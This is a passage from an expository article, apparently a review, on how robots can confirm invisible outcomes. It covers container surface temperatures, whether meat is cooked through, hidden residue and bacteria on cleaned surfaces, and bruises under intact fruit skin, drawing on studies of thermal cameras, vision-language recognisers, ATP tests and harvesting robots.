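Plastic and china containers usually hide their contents as well, so the camera again measures the outside. If the contents are at temperature T and the wall has thickness d and thermal conductivity κ, the outer surface eventually settles at

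Tₛ = Tᵣ + (T − Tᵣ)/(1 + Ud/κ),

where U is the rate at which the surface loses heat to the room, typically about 10 watts per square metre per degree. For water at 60 °C in a room at 21 °C, half a millimetre of ordinary plastic gives a surface temperature of 59 °C. A foam cup with 2 mm walls gives about 46 °C, and a vacuum flask stays close to room temperature. A thick mug that somebody has just filled may still be cool outside.

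Surface warmth can help a robot find a buried object. Yu and colleagues buried a chicken wing at about 50 °C under half a centimetre of cat litter. Thermal images raised the robot's success at digging it up from 14% to 60%. The warm patch showed where the wing was but not how hot it was.

### Choosing a hot object or heating one

A robot can still choose the hotter of two objects if its temperature readings for both are off by the same amount, but an error of a few degrees can make it wrongly conclude that milk has reached 60 °C. All four robots were tested on choosing or finding objects, or on acting in response to heat, so their success rates do not show how well a robot could confirm that it had heated something enough.

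ThermoAct came closest to making task success depend on temperature. When asked for a cold Coke, its planner first used the thermal image to judge whether the can was cold. If the can was warm, the robot served it with a cup of ice, and the task ended when the cup was in place, whether or not the drink became cold. When the robot dealt with a hot hair straightener, it had to switch it off but didn't have to confirm that it had cooled. The VLA signaled when a step was done, but it had learned when to do so from demonstrations, and nothing required the signal to depend on a measured temperature.

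Small temperature differences are also harder to distinguish than hot and cold. In another Thermo-VLA task, the robot had to distinguish iced, slightly cool and hot coffee and pour sugar over the right one. It succeeded in 58% of attempts. Chen and colleagues plan to tell the model how much each object's temperature differs from the background. That measure would still be relative, since the same hot cup differs more from a cold room than from a warm one.

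Riaziat and colleagues used a fixed temperature threshold to control a motorised tool that cuts tissue with electrical heat. Their system treated anything above 60 °C as damaged and adjusted the cutting speed to limit both the width of the damaged strip and the force on the tool. They tested it on a gel that imitates tissue, so the threshold was a proxy for damage to living cells. They suggest examining real tissue under a microscope to confirm the benefit.

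A robot can more easily measure the temperature of milk warming in an open pan. The milk is mostly water, so its emissivity should be close to 0.98, and the camera can look straight down at it. Stirring first brings the surface and the rest of the milk to nearly the same temperature. If the camera's error is at most 1.4 °C, as in the 50 °C calibration, the robot should wait for a reading of at least 61.4 °C before reporting that the milk has reached 60 °C. If steam or a skin on the milk could disturb the reading, it would be safer to put a thermometer in the pan and have the robot read it with an ordinary camera.

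## Doneness: deciding when food is cooked through

Doneness is mostly a change inside the food, where proteins set and bacteria die, and it depends on how hot the inside has become and for how long. A robot cooking a chicken breast can't see this change or reliably infer it from the surface temperature, because the middle heats minutes after the outside. Surface temperature is a good guide when the robot warms a pan of milk, because it can stir the milk to even out the heat.

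From the outside, a robot can observe browning, bubbling and elapsed time, which are all proxies for doneness. Some robot plans include none of them. *EO-1* (2025), which presents a general-purpose model for controlling robots, includes a plan for roasting a steak that ends with pressing the oven's power button. At that point, every object is in the right place, but the steak is still raw.

### How long heat takes to reach the middle

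Heat spreads through solid food by diffusion, as each layer warms the next. The time it needs to spread a distance L is roughly

t ≈ L²/α,

where α is the *thermal diffusivity*, a measure of how quickly temperature differences even out in a material. For meat, α is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ square metres per second, close to the value for water. Heat therefore needs some 13 minutes to spread 1 cm and about 3 minutes to spread half that. Because the distance is squared, a chicken breast 2.5 cm thick needs about 56% longer than one 2 cm thick, and a timer set for the thinner one will leave the other undercooked.

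Actual cooking times can be much shorter than the estimate L²/α. Thiffeault (2022), in *The mathematics of burger flipping*, modelled a 1 cm beef patty that starts at 25 °C on a 200 °C hot plate, and calculated how long it takes for every part to reach 70 °C. L²/α is 830 seconds for this patty, but the calculated time was 283 seconds without flipping, about 80 with one well-timed flip, and 63 with many flips. The times are shorter because the meat has to warm by only 45 degrees, about a quarter of the gap between its starting temperature and the plate's, and because flipping lets heat enter from both sides. The model leaves out moisture and fat, so real patties will differ. Even so, elapsed time is a good proxy for doneness only when everything else stays the same, since the same thickness of meat on the same plate can need one minute or nearly five, depending on how the cook handles it.

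### Asking a model about the pan

Early cooking robots that made pancakes and omelettes relied on heating time. To handle varied ingredients and unfamiliar recipes, Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues had their robot watch the pan instead (*Recognition of Heat-Induced Food State Changes by Time-Series Use of Vision-Language Model*, 2023). They used CLIP, an early vision-language model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text rather than writing answers.

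The robot gives CLIP each camera image with two descriptions, such as "Boiling and bubbling water" and "Not boiling liquid water", and CLIP returns a probability for the first. The robot averages the last ten probabilities and ends the step when the average crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers took one recording, had a person mark the moment when the water boiled, and used the average at that moment.

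The researchers tried cropping the image to the whole pan and to only its contents. The table shows how many seconds apart the robot and a person judged the food to be cooked in new recordings, some made at the original heat setting and some at a different one.

| Change | Whole pan, same heat | Whole pan, different heat | Contents only, same heat | Contents only, different heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
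| Water boiling | 1.6 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 48.9 |
| Butter melting | 12.6 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 22.9 |
| Onions browning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 113.4 | 107.6 |

The perfect scores for onions overstate how well the method works. Reflections from the robot's arm and spatula disrupted the readings, so the robot took pictures only when it paused stirring, which left the method few moments to choose from. With a frying egg, the method failed in three of the four conditions.

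The wording of the descriptions also mattered, and mentioning a visible sign usually helped. The curve for "Melted liquid butter" rose almost three times as steeply as the one for "Melted butter". When the picture was cropped to the water, the curve for "Water that is boiling" fell as the water came to the boil. The researchers chose the wording with the steepest rise, but steepness is an unreliable guide to timing. For onions, the contents-only curve was slightly steeper than the whole-pan curve, but the cooking time it gave was off by nearly two minutes.

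Kawaharazuka, Kanazawa and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Object State Recognition for Cooking Robots Using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models*, removed much of this guesswork. They wrote up to 50 descriptions for each food and had an optimiser decide how much weight to give each one. It fits the combined similarity score to an S-shaped curve,

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(t − m))),

where s is the steepness and m is the time of the midpoint, and looks for the weights that maximise

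E = sm/σ,

where σ is the error of the fit. A high E means a clean, abrupt change late in the recording. The step ends when the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, reaches 0.8.

This procedure needs no labelled images, but it assumes that the food's appearance changes most towards the end. This holds for water, and CLIP with optimised weights detected boiling to within about a second. An egg changes most at the start, when the white turns almost at once from clear to opaque. After that, only the yolk changes colour, and only slightly. In most of the egg tests the score rose sharply early on and then stayed level, so the robot had no late change to detect. Kawaharazuka and colleagues expected better models to notice the subtler changes, and current VLMs are far more capable than CLIP. But even a model that tracked the yolk's colour perfectly would only have information about the egg's surface.

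A third study, *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition* (Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues, 2024), used this kind of recogniser in a kitchen. It replaced the written descriptions with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal representation of the images. To train the classifier, a person divided three recordings of each change into "before" and "after". On a fourth recording, the classifier detected the change 4 seconds late for butter, 1 second early for boiling water and 7 seconds early for the egg.

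This time the contents-only crop worked better. In a preliminary test with the whole pan in view, the classifier labeled the egg cooked after 49 seconds, while a person judged it cooked after 115. The 2023 study had suggested that CLIP's training data contained more pictures of whole pans than of their contents. That imbalance may matter less once a classifier replaces the descriptions. The reversal could also be chance, because each comparison used very few recordings.

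The robot then fried an egg in butter from a written recipe. It poured the egg into a pan that was already very hot and took some time to put the bowl down. When it started checking, it judged the egg cooked almost immediately. The egg held together when it went onto the plate, and the researchers ate the robot's dishes and found them tasty. Still, the run is weak evidence that the check worked. The egg may have been cooked by the time the robot had put the bowl down, but a classifier that labeled the egg cooked when it first whitened would have given the same result. A single wrong label can also end the step too early, because the robot checks ten images a second and stops at the first one that the classifier labels "after". In another run, the robot judged that the butter had melted when some of it still seemed solid.

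Kitchen images can also contain misleading cues. In *OnionBot*, Cobley and Boyle (2020) built a stove-top assistant with a separate image classifier for each recipe. If they always stirred the onions with a wooden spoon during training, the classifier treated the spoon as a sign of the onion stage, so they had to vary the utensils. *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (2025) reports that VLMs lost track of a recipe when steam blurred the picture, something blocked the view into the pan, or a step barely changed the food's appearance.

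### Stopping when the food matches a picture

A camera has a steadier view of food in an oven. *Real-Time Cooked Food Image Synthesis and Visual Cooking Progress Monitoring* (Gupta, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for an oven with a camera in its roof. The system photographs the raw food and generates three pictures of how that particular item should look when lightly, normally and heavily cooked, and the user picks one. The oven then takes a photograph every 30 seconds, compares it with the chosen picture and stops when the similarity peaks, without using any other sensor to decide.

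Ordinary measures of image similarity hardly change as food cooks, so Gupta and colleagues trained their own. For two images taken a time δt apart in a cooking session of length T, the network learns to give a similarity of

1 − δt/T.

The first and last images of a session should therefore score 0, and two identical images should score 1. The training data came from 1,708 sessions covering 30 recipes. Most were for baked goods, potatoes and pizza, but they also included chicken drumsticks, salmon and meatballs. Chefs marked when an item reached each of the three stages.

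In human evaluations, the oven stopped at the doneness the user wanted in about 90% of cases. Gupta and colleagues had less success with the more obvious approach of training networks to identify the stage directly. Choosing among three stages for each of five recipes, the networks were right only about half the time. Differences in thickness, moisture and seasoning caused errors, some of which can be avoided by starting from a picture of the item being cooked.

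The score measures whether the food looked the way the user wanted. Appearance is most of what matters for a croissant, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a thermometer probe is no use for pastry or pizza crust. But a chicken drumstick also has to be cooked through, and the oven derives its target from a photograph of the outside, so two drumsticks that look alike get the same target even if one is still frozen at the bone. The training sessions also used the oven's automatic programme for each recipe, with the same temperature and timing every time. Browning therefore matched the state of the inside more closely than it would in a home kitchen, where people open the door and change the settings.

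### Meat that browns too early

Minced beef can look cooked before it is safe to eat. In *Color of Cooked Ground Beef as It Relates to Doneness*, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) tells cooks to heat it to 160 °F (71 °C) throughout and to check it with a thermometer. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from a fast-food chain made hundreds of people ill and killed four. Until 1997, FSIS still advised people without a thermometer to cook patties until the centre and the juices were no longer pink. It dropped that advice after experiments showed that some patties look well done at 131 °F (55 °C). In its own survey of fresh minced beef from across the country, more than 25% of patties turned brown before reaching the safe temperature.

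The cause is a pigment called myoglobin, which is purplish-red without oxygen and bright red with it, but turns brown after long storage or too much exposure to air. Cooking also turns it brown, so meat that has already browned in the fridge doesn't change colour in the pan. Meat that is less acidic than usual can instead stay pink above 71 °C, and a robot relying on colour would keep cooking it until it was dry. Some patties look identical at 66 °C and 71 °C, so a camera can't tell which temperature they have reached, just as it couldn't distinguish the two plugs in the first section.

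Hunt, Killinger and Campbell (1999), in *Incidence of premature browning during cooking in ground beef purchased at retail*, bought minced beef from two supermarkets over eight days, cooked 64 patties to 55 °C and cut them open. By their criterion, 30 of the 64 (47%) were already brown, meaning at most slightly pink. A colour check at that temperature would have made 30 false acceptances. The rate depended on how people had stored the meat and which part of the package it came from:

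| Meat | Outer part of package | Inner part of package |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in the morning, cooked within an hour | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| Bought in the afternoon, cooked the next morning | 56.3% | 25.0% |

A robot handed a patty usually knows none of this history, so it can't tell how far to trust the colour.

Hunt and colleagues put the chance of leaving live bacteria in a patty cooked until brown at nearly one in two, but their experiment doesn't establish that figure. Many packages contain no dangerous bacteria, which lowers the risk. However, the 34 patties that were still pink at 55 °C could have turned brown at 60 °C, which is also too low, and that would raise it. These results are also for the colour of the inside, while a camera above the pan can record only the outside, which browns sooner.

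Colour is also an unreliable sign that chicken is safe to eat. In *Cooking chicken at home*, Langsrud, Sørheim and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,969 European households and found that half judged whether chicken was done by its colour inside. They then injected breast fillets with *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* and cooked them to different core temperatures. The meat changed colour below 60 °C, when fewer than 99.9% of the bacteria had died. In a heavily contaminated fillet, enough can survive to make somebody ill. The meat's texture did not indicate how many had survived either.

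Bacteria die faster as the temperature rises, and a few degrees make a large difference. Microbiologists describe this with the *D-value*, the time needed to kill 90% of them. For *Salmonella* in chicken, *Review of Quantitative Microbial Risk Assessment in Poultry Meat* gives a D-value of about 24 minutes at 55 °C and 6 seconds at 70 °C. Between those temperatures it falls tenfold for every 6.3 degrees:

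D(T) = 6 seconds × 10^((70 − T)/6.3).

If T(t) is the temperature at some point in the meat over time, the number of tenfold reductions there is

N = ∫ dt/D(T(t)).

One minute at 70 °C gives ten tenfold reductions in bacteria, which would take four hours at 55 °C. Safety therefore depends on the whole temperature history, but official limits simplify this to a single temperature at which bacteria die quickly. *Self-Reported Food Handling Behaviors of U.S. Consumers While Grilling Poultry and Meat* lists the US limits as 73.9 °C for poultry, 71.1 °C for minced meat and 62.8 °C for whole cuts of beef, pork or lamb. Whole cuts have a lower limit because most of their bacteria are on the surface, while mincing spreads them throughout the meat. A robot that recorded the core temperature continuously could integrate the rate at which bacteria die over time and stop cooking sooner, which would leave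 the meat juicier.

### A thermometer in the middle

The usual way to measure the temperature inside food is to pierce it with a probe thermometer, a thin metal spike with a temperature sensor near the tip. Hunt and colleagues used one built into a hypodermic needle little more than a millimetre wide, which they periodically pushed into the centre of each patty as it cooked. FSIS recommends pushing the probe at least half an inch (1.3 cm) into the thickest part, and inserting it from the side if the patty is too thin to measure from above.

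Some probes stay in the food. Lin, Yang and Zhang (2018), in *Design and Implementation of Smart Cooking Based on Amazon Echo*, connected one to a phone app and a voice assistant. Their app predicts the remaining time by assuming that the temperature will keep rising at its current rate:

time remaining = (Δtime/Δtemperature) × (target − current temperature).

The formula predicts far too long a wait at first, because heat takes time to diffuse into the middle of a roast and the temperature there barely rises. The prediction improves once the heat reaches the middle. The middle also keeps warming for a while after the food leaves the oven, because the outer layers are still hotter.

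A robot arm could use the same instrument, and some robot tasks already depend on temperature. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, includes a task in which the robot must add ingredients to a pot in the right order, turn on the heat and switch to "keep warm" within two seconds of the temperature reaching 80 °C. The criterion doesn't check whether the ingredients have cooked through.

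For a robot probing meat, the main difficulty is hitting the coldest point. Consider a patty 2.5 cm thick, heated from both sides, with its faces at about 100 °C because water is boiling off them. If the centre is at 60 °C, the temperature at a distance x from it is roughly

T(x) = 100 − 40 cos(πx/2.5),

with x in centimetres. A tip 5 mm off centre reads 68 °C, and one 6 mm off reads 71 °C, so the robot would pass a patty whose centre is 11 degrees too cold. The keypoints in *kPAM 2.0* were typically off by about 5 mm, which is accurate enough to pick up a patty but not to probe one. Any miss gives too high a reading, because everything around the centre is hotter. Pushing the tip past the middle, drawing it back slowly and keeping the lowest reading would avoid much of this error.

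Slow sensors can instead lead a robot to overcook meat. Langsrud and colleagues found that thermometers for home use take a long time to respond. If a robot pulls a cool probe out before the reading settles, it gets too low a temperature and keeps cooking meat that is already done. This makes the meal worse but not unsafe.

Even a perfect reading at the centre measures the temperature at only one point. In Langsrud and colleagues' experiment, bacteria survived on the side of the fillet facing away from the pan even though the core had reached 70 °C. Thiffeault's model shows how this can happen, because the top of an unflipped patty cooks last. The robot could turn the meat again before measuring, or check the exposed surface with a thermal camera. FSIS advises taking a second reading elsewhere if the first is in doubt, and irregular pieces such as a whole chicken probably need several readings.

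Each reading makes a hole, which lets out some juice and would burst the yolk of a fried egg. A probe that has been in undercooked meat can also carry bacteria to the next piece, so the robot has to wash it between uses. Both are reasons to probe rarely, and the robot can use proxies to decide when. It can estimate from thickness and elapsed time when the middle should be nearly done, and measure sooner if the meat browns before then. If the meat has browned early, the robot loses a few seconds on an unnecessary reading, but it still measures meat that stays pink once the estimated time is up.

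## Cleanliness: checking for residue that does not show

A thermometer probe that has been in undercooked chicken can look spotless after a wipe and still carry bacteria to the next piece. "Clean" can mean that the cloth passed over the whole surface, that no stain is visible, or that the residue or microbes left behind are below a limit. A robot can track its cloth with keypoints and joint readings and look for stains with a camera, but neither method measures how many bacteria remain.

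### When the plan assumes the result

Some robots plan with a list of facts that are either true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write the preconditions and effects for a household robot's actions. To wipe furniture, the robot must be at the furniture and holding a washed cloth. Afterwards the cloth is dirty and the fact "furniture-cleaned" is true.

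Guan and colleagues marked two mistakes in this description. It required a flat surface, although the robot might have to wipe a bathtub, and it did not require the thing in the robot's hand to be a cloth. They did not mark the effect as a mistake. Classical planning assumes that every action succeeds, which lets the planner determine that the robot has to wash its cloth first. But a robot that used "furniture-cleaned" as its completion check would accept every wipe it finished, so the check would have a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as the rule that accepts every plug.

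A record of the wipe is better evidence. The whiteboard test in *kPAM 2.0* uses such a record to catch some bad wipes, but it would pass a wipe that smeared the ink.

### Counting stain pixels

Smearing can undo most of the benefit of covering a surface. *Push-Wiper* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a robot arm to clean ketchup and peanut butter off a table with a sponge. In the first, the robot repeatedly swept the whole area along a fixed path. In the second, it planned one long stroke through all the stains, took a new photograph and repeated the process. In the third, the team's own Push-Wiper method, it used shorter strokes to push the stain inwards into a compact heap, taking a new photograph before each stroke. With every method, the robot pressed with 20 newtons and scraped its sponge after each pass.

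Software classified each pixel as stained or clean from its colour and brightness. If N is the number of stained pixels, the cleaning score is

100 × (1 − N(after)/N(before)).

| Method | Ketchup | Peanut butter |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the whole area | 54 | 11 |
| One long stroke at a time | 58 | 32 |
| Push-Wiper | 92 | 87 |

Each score is the average of 20 trials. The sponge swept the whole area, yet almost nine-tenths of the peanut butter stain remained. Some of it had only moved, and a run could have a negative score if the stain covered more of the table than before. The comparison favored the other two methods, because Lu and colleagues used the best score that each reached at any point in the time Push-Wiper needed. When the robot followed Push-Wiper by dabbing up the heap, rinsing the sponge and wiping the whole area, the scores rose to 100 for ketchup and 98.5 for peanut butter,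 in five trials each.

The score measures the area of a stain, not the amount of material in it, so a thick blob counts the same as a thin film of the same area. In one test, Lu and colleagues scattered five black discs on the table. A sponge can't pick up discs, so they gave a score of 100 if the robot pushed all five into one group, even though the discs were still on the table. The robot did this in all ten trials.

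Kowalewski, Hajjafar and colleagues (2025), in *SCCRUB*, used pixel counts to test a soft robot arm with a spinning brush. They microwaved ketchup onto a glass plate until it began to burn, and spread blueberry preserve on a toilet seat. A person wetted each surface before the robot scrubbed it, and rinsed it afterwards. On the plate, the number of stained pixels fell from 575,188 to 1,624, a reduction of 99.7%, while wetting and rinsing alone removed 33%. On the seat, the number fell by 99.8% with scrubbing and by 61% with only wetting and rinsing.

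For the plate, a pixel counted as ketchup if its red value was above 25 and higher than its green and blue values. For the seat, any sufficiently dark pixel counted as preserve. Neither test would detect a film of clear grease. Kowalewski and colleagues also left out a strip along the edges, where reflections and shadows distorted the count, so residue there would not have affected the score. The robot had no camera and followed a programmed path, so the experimenters, not the robot, checked for residue. They suggest adding a camera to find missed areas.

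Researchers choose stains like these because a camera can measure them. In *Characterization of a Meso-Scale Wearable Robot for Bathing Assistance*, Liu, Patil and colleagues (2022) put blue powder on a person's forearm because the powder stands out from skin, and reported that their robot removed 94.4% of the visible powder. Such stains make trials easy to repeat and compare without a laboratory, but the scores don't show how much invisible residue the robot removed.

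Even a score of 99.7% would be modest for removing microbes. Removing 99.7% of a million bacteria from a surface leaves 3,000. That is about 2.5 tenfold reductions, while holding chicken at 70 °C for a minute achieves ten for *Salmonella*.

### The same surfaces, judged four ways

Hospitals have long had to check for invisible contamination. Snyder, Holyoak and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of visual inspection compared with non-microbiologic methods*, tested 290 frequently touched surfaces, such as bed rails and light switches, in 20 rooms of a Boston hospital after patients had left and staff had cleaned.

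A surface failed the visual inspection if it had any dust, hair, tape, moisture or other dirt on it. The researchers had also put a spot of *fluorescent marker* on each surface before the patient arrived. This gel is hard to see in ordinary light but glows under an ultraviolet lamp, and the surface failed if any of it was left. The marker shows whether somebody wiped that spot thoroughly, but it does not directly measure microbes.

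An *ATP test* looks for adenosine triphosphate, a molecule found in all living cells. The tester rubs a swab over an area about 5 cm square and mixes the sample with an enzyme that gives off light when it reacts with ATP. A meter measures the light in relative light units (RLU), and a surface passed if the reading was below 250. For the *culture*, the researchers rubbed other swabs over a neighbouring patch, transferred the sample to a plate of nutrient jelly and counted the colonies of bacteria after 24 hours at 37 °C. A surface counted as clean if its sample produced five or fewer colonies. The table uses the culture result as the correct answer.

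| Test | Surfaces passed | False acceptances, of 81 dirty surfaces | False rejections, of 209 clean surfaces | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 209 (72%) | – | – | – |
| ATP | 192 (66%) | 45 | 62 | 0.57 |
| Visual inspection | 165 (57%) | 39 | 83 | 0.56 |
| Fluorescent marker | 143 (49%) | 36 | 102 | 0.53 |

None of the three quick tests did much better than guessing. Of the surfaces that looked clean, 24% were over the culture limit, compared with 28% of all surfaces, so appearance was barely informative. Only 9 of 20 bed rails looked clean, yet the rails averaged 1.5 colonies. Toilet flush handles averaged 134 colonies even though 16 of 19 looked clean, but a few very dirty ones may account for most of that.

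Some of the disagreement arises because the study took its ATP and culture swabs from neighbouring patches, so both results could have been correct for their own patch. Visible marks are also often harmless. *Effectiveness of Surface Cleaning and Disinfection in a Brazilian Healthcare Facility* attributes some failed inspections to scratches, peeling paint and ink stains. A robot told to clean until it sees no marks could keep scrubbing a scratch.

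In *The role of ATP bioluminescence in monitoring surface hygiene in hospital settings*, Kotsiou, Gouta and colleagues (2026) point out that ATP tests can't distinguish microbes from food or blood, and that readings vary with the surface material, leftover disinfectant and the make of the meter. The first problem matters less in a kitchen, where a robot should remove food residue anyway.

ATP tests also have no agreed threshold. Silva, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning and disinfection in neonatal intensive care units*, started with the usual limit of 250 RLU but found that limits of 28 in one unit and 38 in the other best matched culture. *Assessing and upgrading the cleanliness of the emergency department* uses a limit of 45. A reading of 100 would therefore pass in Boston and fail in the emergency department. Silva and colleagues also compared ATP readings with colony counts separately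 for each surface, unit and phase of their study. Only two of the 36 correlations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and in one of them, surfaces with more bacteria had lower ATP readings.

Culture is the most direct of these tests, but it takes a day or more, which is too long for a robot to wait before putting its cloth away. It can also miss living microbes that don't grow on the plate. Studies differ in how many colonies they allow on a clean surface. Silva and colleagues pressed plates directly onto surfaces and allowed up to 2.5 colonies per square centimetre, or 60 on a plate. Snyder and colleagues used swabs and allowed five colonies from an area of similar size, partly because they expected swabs to yield fewer.

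Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of visual inspection, practices observation and aerobic colony count*, come close to testing all three meanings of "clean" at once. Of 569 samples from a Taiwanese intensive care unit, 47.1% came from surfaces where staff had followed the cleaning rules, 73.3% came from surfaces that looked clean, and 90.5% met the limit of 2.5 colonies per square centimetre. The three checks agreed on only 43.1% of the samples. At least 43% met the bacterial limit even though staff had not followed the rules.

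The researchers conclude that watching how people clean is more reliable than looking at the result, but the evidence for this is weak. Correct practice had a correlation of 0.23 with culture results, compared with 0.18 for appearance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Using a human observer is expensive, but a robot can record its own path and pressure throughout every wipe.

### Robots with ultraviolet lamps

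Many food residues glow under ultraviolet light, so a robot's camera can find some dirt it would otherwise miss. Vision Systems Design's *Next-Generation Tank Cleaning* describes AJCsens, a machine from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that cleans industrial food tanks. It rinses the tank, scans the walls under an ultraviolet lamp, then cleans only the spots that still glow and rescans until none are left. Stainless steel doesn't glow, so proteins, fats and oils stand out against it. Fraunhofer began a two-month stress test of the machine in November 2025.

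This loop checks the result and not just the path, but it stops when nothing glows, even if residue remains. Fraunhofer IVV's *Rethinking cleaning processes* notes that burnt-on food may not fluoresce, so the institute has built a sensor that uses white light as well as ultraviolet. SCCRUB's burnt ketchup might be obvious in an ordinary photograph but dark under an ultraviolet lamp, while a film of oil could be visible only under the lamp.

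Bacteria also glow faintly under ultraviolet light. Iqbal, Burks and colleagues (2026), in *Handheld UV-C Fluorescence Imaging with Cascaded Denoising and Deep Learning*, put samples of *E. coli* on steel, rubber and two kinds of plastic and photographed them with a handheld ultraviolet camera. A neural network then classified the images into four concentrations: zero, 1 million, 10 million or 100 million bacteria per millilitre. Its accuracy averaged 94%, ranging from 87% on white plastic to 98% on steel and white rubber.

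These are very heavy contaminations. A 0.01 ml droplet at the lowest of the three concentrations, spread over a square centimetre, would leave 10,000 bacteria there, 4,000 times the number of colonies that the hospital limit allows. The researchers also picked out the clearest frames by hand and discarded recordings made from 30 cm away because the glow was too weak. A robot arm could hold the camera at the 8 to 15 cm used for the other recordings, but the camera would still have trouble telling living bacteria from dead ones, which contain the same glowing amino acids.

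Other robots use ultraviolet light to kill microbes instead of finding them. In *Surface Disinfection using Ultraviolet Light with a Mobile Manipulation Robot* (Sanchez and Smart, 2021), a robot planned a lamp's path so that, according to a model of the light, every part of a surface received a large enough dose. It then displayed the result for a person to verify. The dose is the light's intensity multiplied by the exposure time, so the robot can calculate it from the lamp's recorded movements. This calculation is a much better basis for reporting success than a planner's "furniture-cleaned", but it is still a prediction. Shadows can reduce the dose that reaches a surface (Infection Control Today, 2026), and dirt can also block the light from reaching microbes.

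A case from Rwanda shows how to test such a prediction. SHEA's *Embracing Robots in Infection Prevention* describes researchers decontaminating equipment exposed to the Marburg virus. Swabs showed that chemical disinfectants had failed on an infusion pump and a blood-clotting analyser, possibly because of dried blood or the shape of the devices. The researchers then used an ultraviolet robot, and new swabs indicated that it had worked.

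Dishwashing robots mostly rely on ordinary vision. GlobalSpec's *Robot automates dishwashing in commercial kitchens* describes a machine by Dishcraft Robotics that turned each rinsed plate in front of a camera to check for leftover food. The company said its sensors could detect particles too small for people to see, according to The Batch's *AI does the dishes*. Plates of known shape and colour under fixed lighting are among the easiest surfaces for a camera to inspect, but a plate free of particles can still have a film of grease or bacteria.

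### The sponge as a source of dirt

A robot can also make a surface dirtier by wiping it. Suppose it mops up juice from raw chicken and its sponge picks up a million bacteria. If the sponge then leaves a thousandth of its load on every 100 square centimetres it wipes, each patch of a clean worktop receives about 1,000 bacteria, or 10 per square centimetre. That would be four times the hospital limit if every bacterium grew into a colony. Over a worktop of 3,000 square centimetres, the sponge would lose only about 3% of its load, so the last patch would be nearly as contaminated as the first. The robot could spread this contamination while following a perfect path, and a camera would probably not detect it.

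Scraping the sponge between strokes in the Push-Wiper tests removes visible food, but the sweeping method smeared peanut butter even with a freshly scraped sponge. Rinsing and squeezing remove more than scraping does, but the sponge may still carry bacteria, which the peanut butter scores don't measure.

GPT-4's description of wiping handles the cloth's cleanliness better than the table's. It requires a washed cloth and marks the cloth as dirty after one wipe, so the robot has to wash or replace it before wiping anything else. But it also assumes that washing makes the cloth clean, so a cloth washed in dirty water would still meet the requirement. Using a new disposable cloth for each surface would avoid most of the problem, and the robot could keep separate cloths for raw meat and for tables.

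After raw chicken has been on a worktop, a robot could clear away the visible food, wipe the surface with a fresh cloth along a recorded path, and leave disinfectant on it for as long as the label requires. Silva and colleagues introduced a disinfectant that has to stay wet on the surface for ten minutes. A robot can time this, and a camera may be able to confirm from the shine that the surface is still wet. Someone would still have to culture samples from the worktop periodically to find out how often the procedure fails.

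## Internal damage: bruises under an intact skin

A robot that puts an apple in the right crate may have bruised it on the way. A fresh bruise often doesn't show, because the damage is in the flesh under unbroken skin. The bruise turns brown well after the robot has reported success.

### How a grip bruises fruit

In *V2F*, a study of robots handling dates, Shami, Wali and colleagues (2026) describe what happens as a fruit is squeezed harder. At first it deforms in proportion to the force. At the *bioyield point*, cells in the flesh begin to rupture, but the skin stays whole until the rupture point, when it punctures or cracks. *Mechanical Resistance of New Apple Genotypes for Automated Harvesting* reports that in apples, too, the first cells break beneath the skin without any outward sign. *Multiscale Modeling and Simulation of Falling Collision Damage Sensitivity of Kiwifruit* describes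 how the damaged flesh then browns and the bruise can spread during storage.

Steady pressure has to be quite high to bruise fruit under an intact skin. In *Research on Damage Properties of Apples Based on Static Compression*, experimenters pressed a Red Fuji apple while watching its flesh, and first saw internal damage at 112.5 newtons. In the computer model in *Multiscale Static Compressive Damage Characteristics of Kiwifruit*, the flesh withstands 76 newtons, which shortens the fruit by 5%, but has begun to yield at 148 newtons, which shortens it by 10%. A gripper can cause damage with much less force if a narrow finger or a hard edge concentrates it on a small area.

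In *Unsupervised learning segmentation for dynamic speckle activity images* (2014), researchers dropped a 134 g steel ball from 20 cm onto Red Delicious apples and could not find the resulting bruises by eye. The colour change takes a few days to show, and this variety's dark red skin helps to hide it.

### Waiting for the bruise to appear

The simplest test is to store the fruit and inspect it again later. Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*, using apples picked by a robot with two suction arms. A soft silicone cup seals against the apple and pulls with about 45 newtons, and the arm twists to break the stem. The arm then drops the apple onto foam, and conveyors carry it to a bin.

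The team graded one set of apples immediately. Of the 297 robot-picked apples, 91.2% earned the top US grade, compared with 98.0% of the 299 hand-picked apples sent through the same conveyors. The whole difference came from Pink Lady apples, which may tolerate the pulling and twisting less well. The team inspected another set, all Nicoter apples, after a month in cold storage.

| How the apples were picked | Apples | Bruised | Punctured |
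|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 60% of full speed | 188 | 4.9% | 19.1% |
| Robot at 95% of full speed | 198 | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| By hand, then through the robot's conveyors | 188 | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| By hand only | 173 | 1.3% | 6.5% |

These percentages correspond to only about nine, five, two and two bruised apples. Across both speeds, the robot bruised about 14 of 386 apples, compared with 4 of 361 in the two hand-picked groups. If each apple counts as an independent trial, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so the robot probably bruises more apples than people do. The difference between the robot's two speeds could easily be due to chance, and it would be odd if moving faster caused less bruising.

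The two inspections covered different varieties from different states, so they can't show how many apples looked sound at first and developed bruises later. Measuring that would require grading the same fruit twice.

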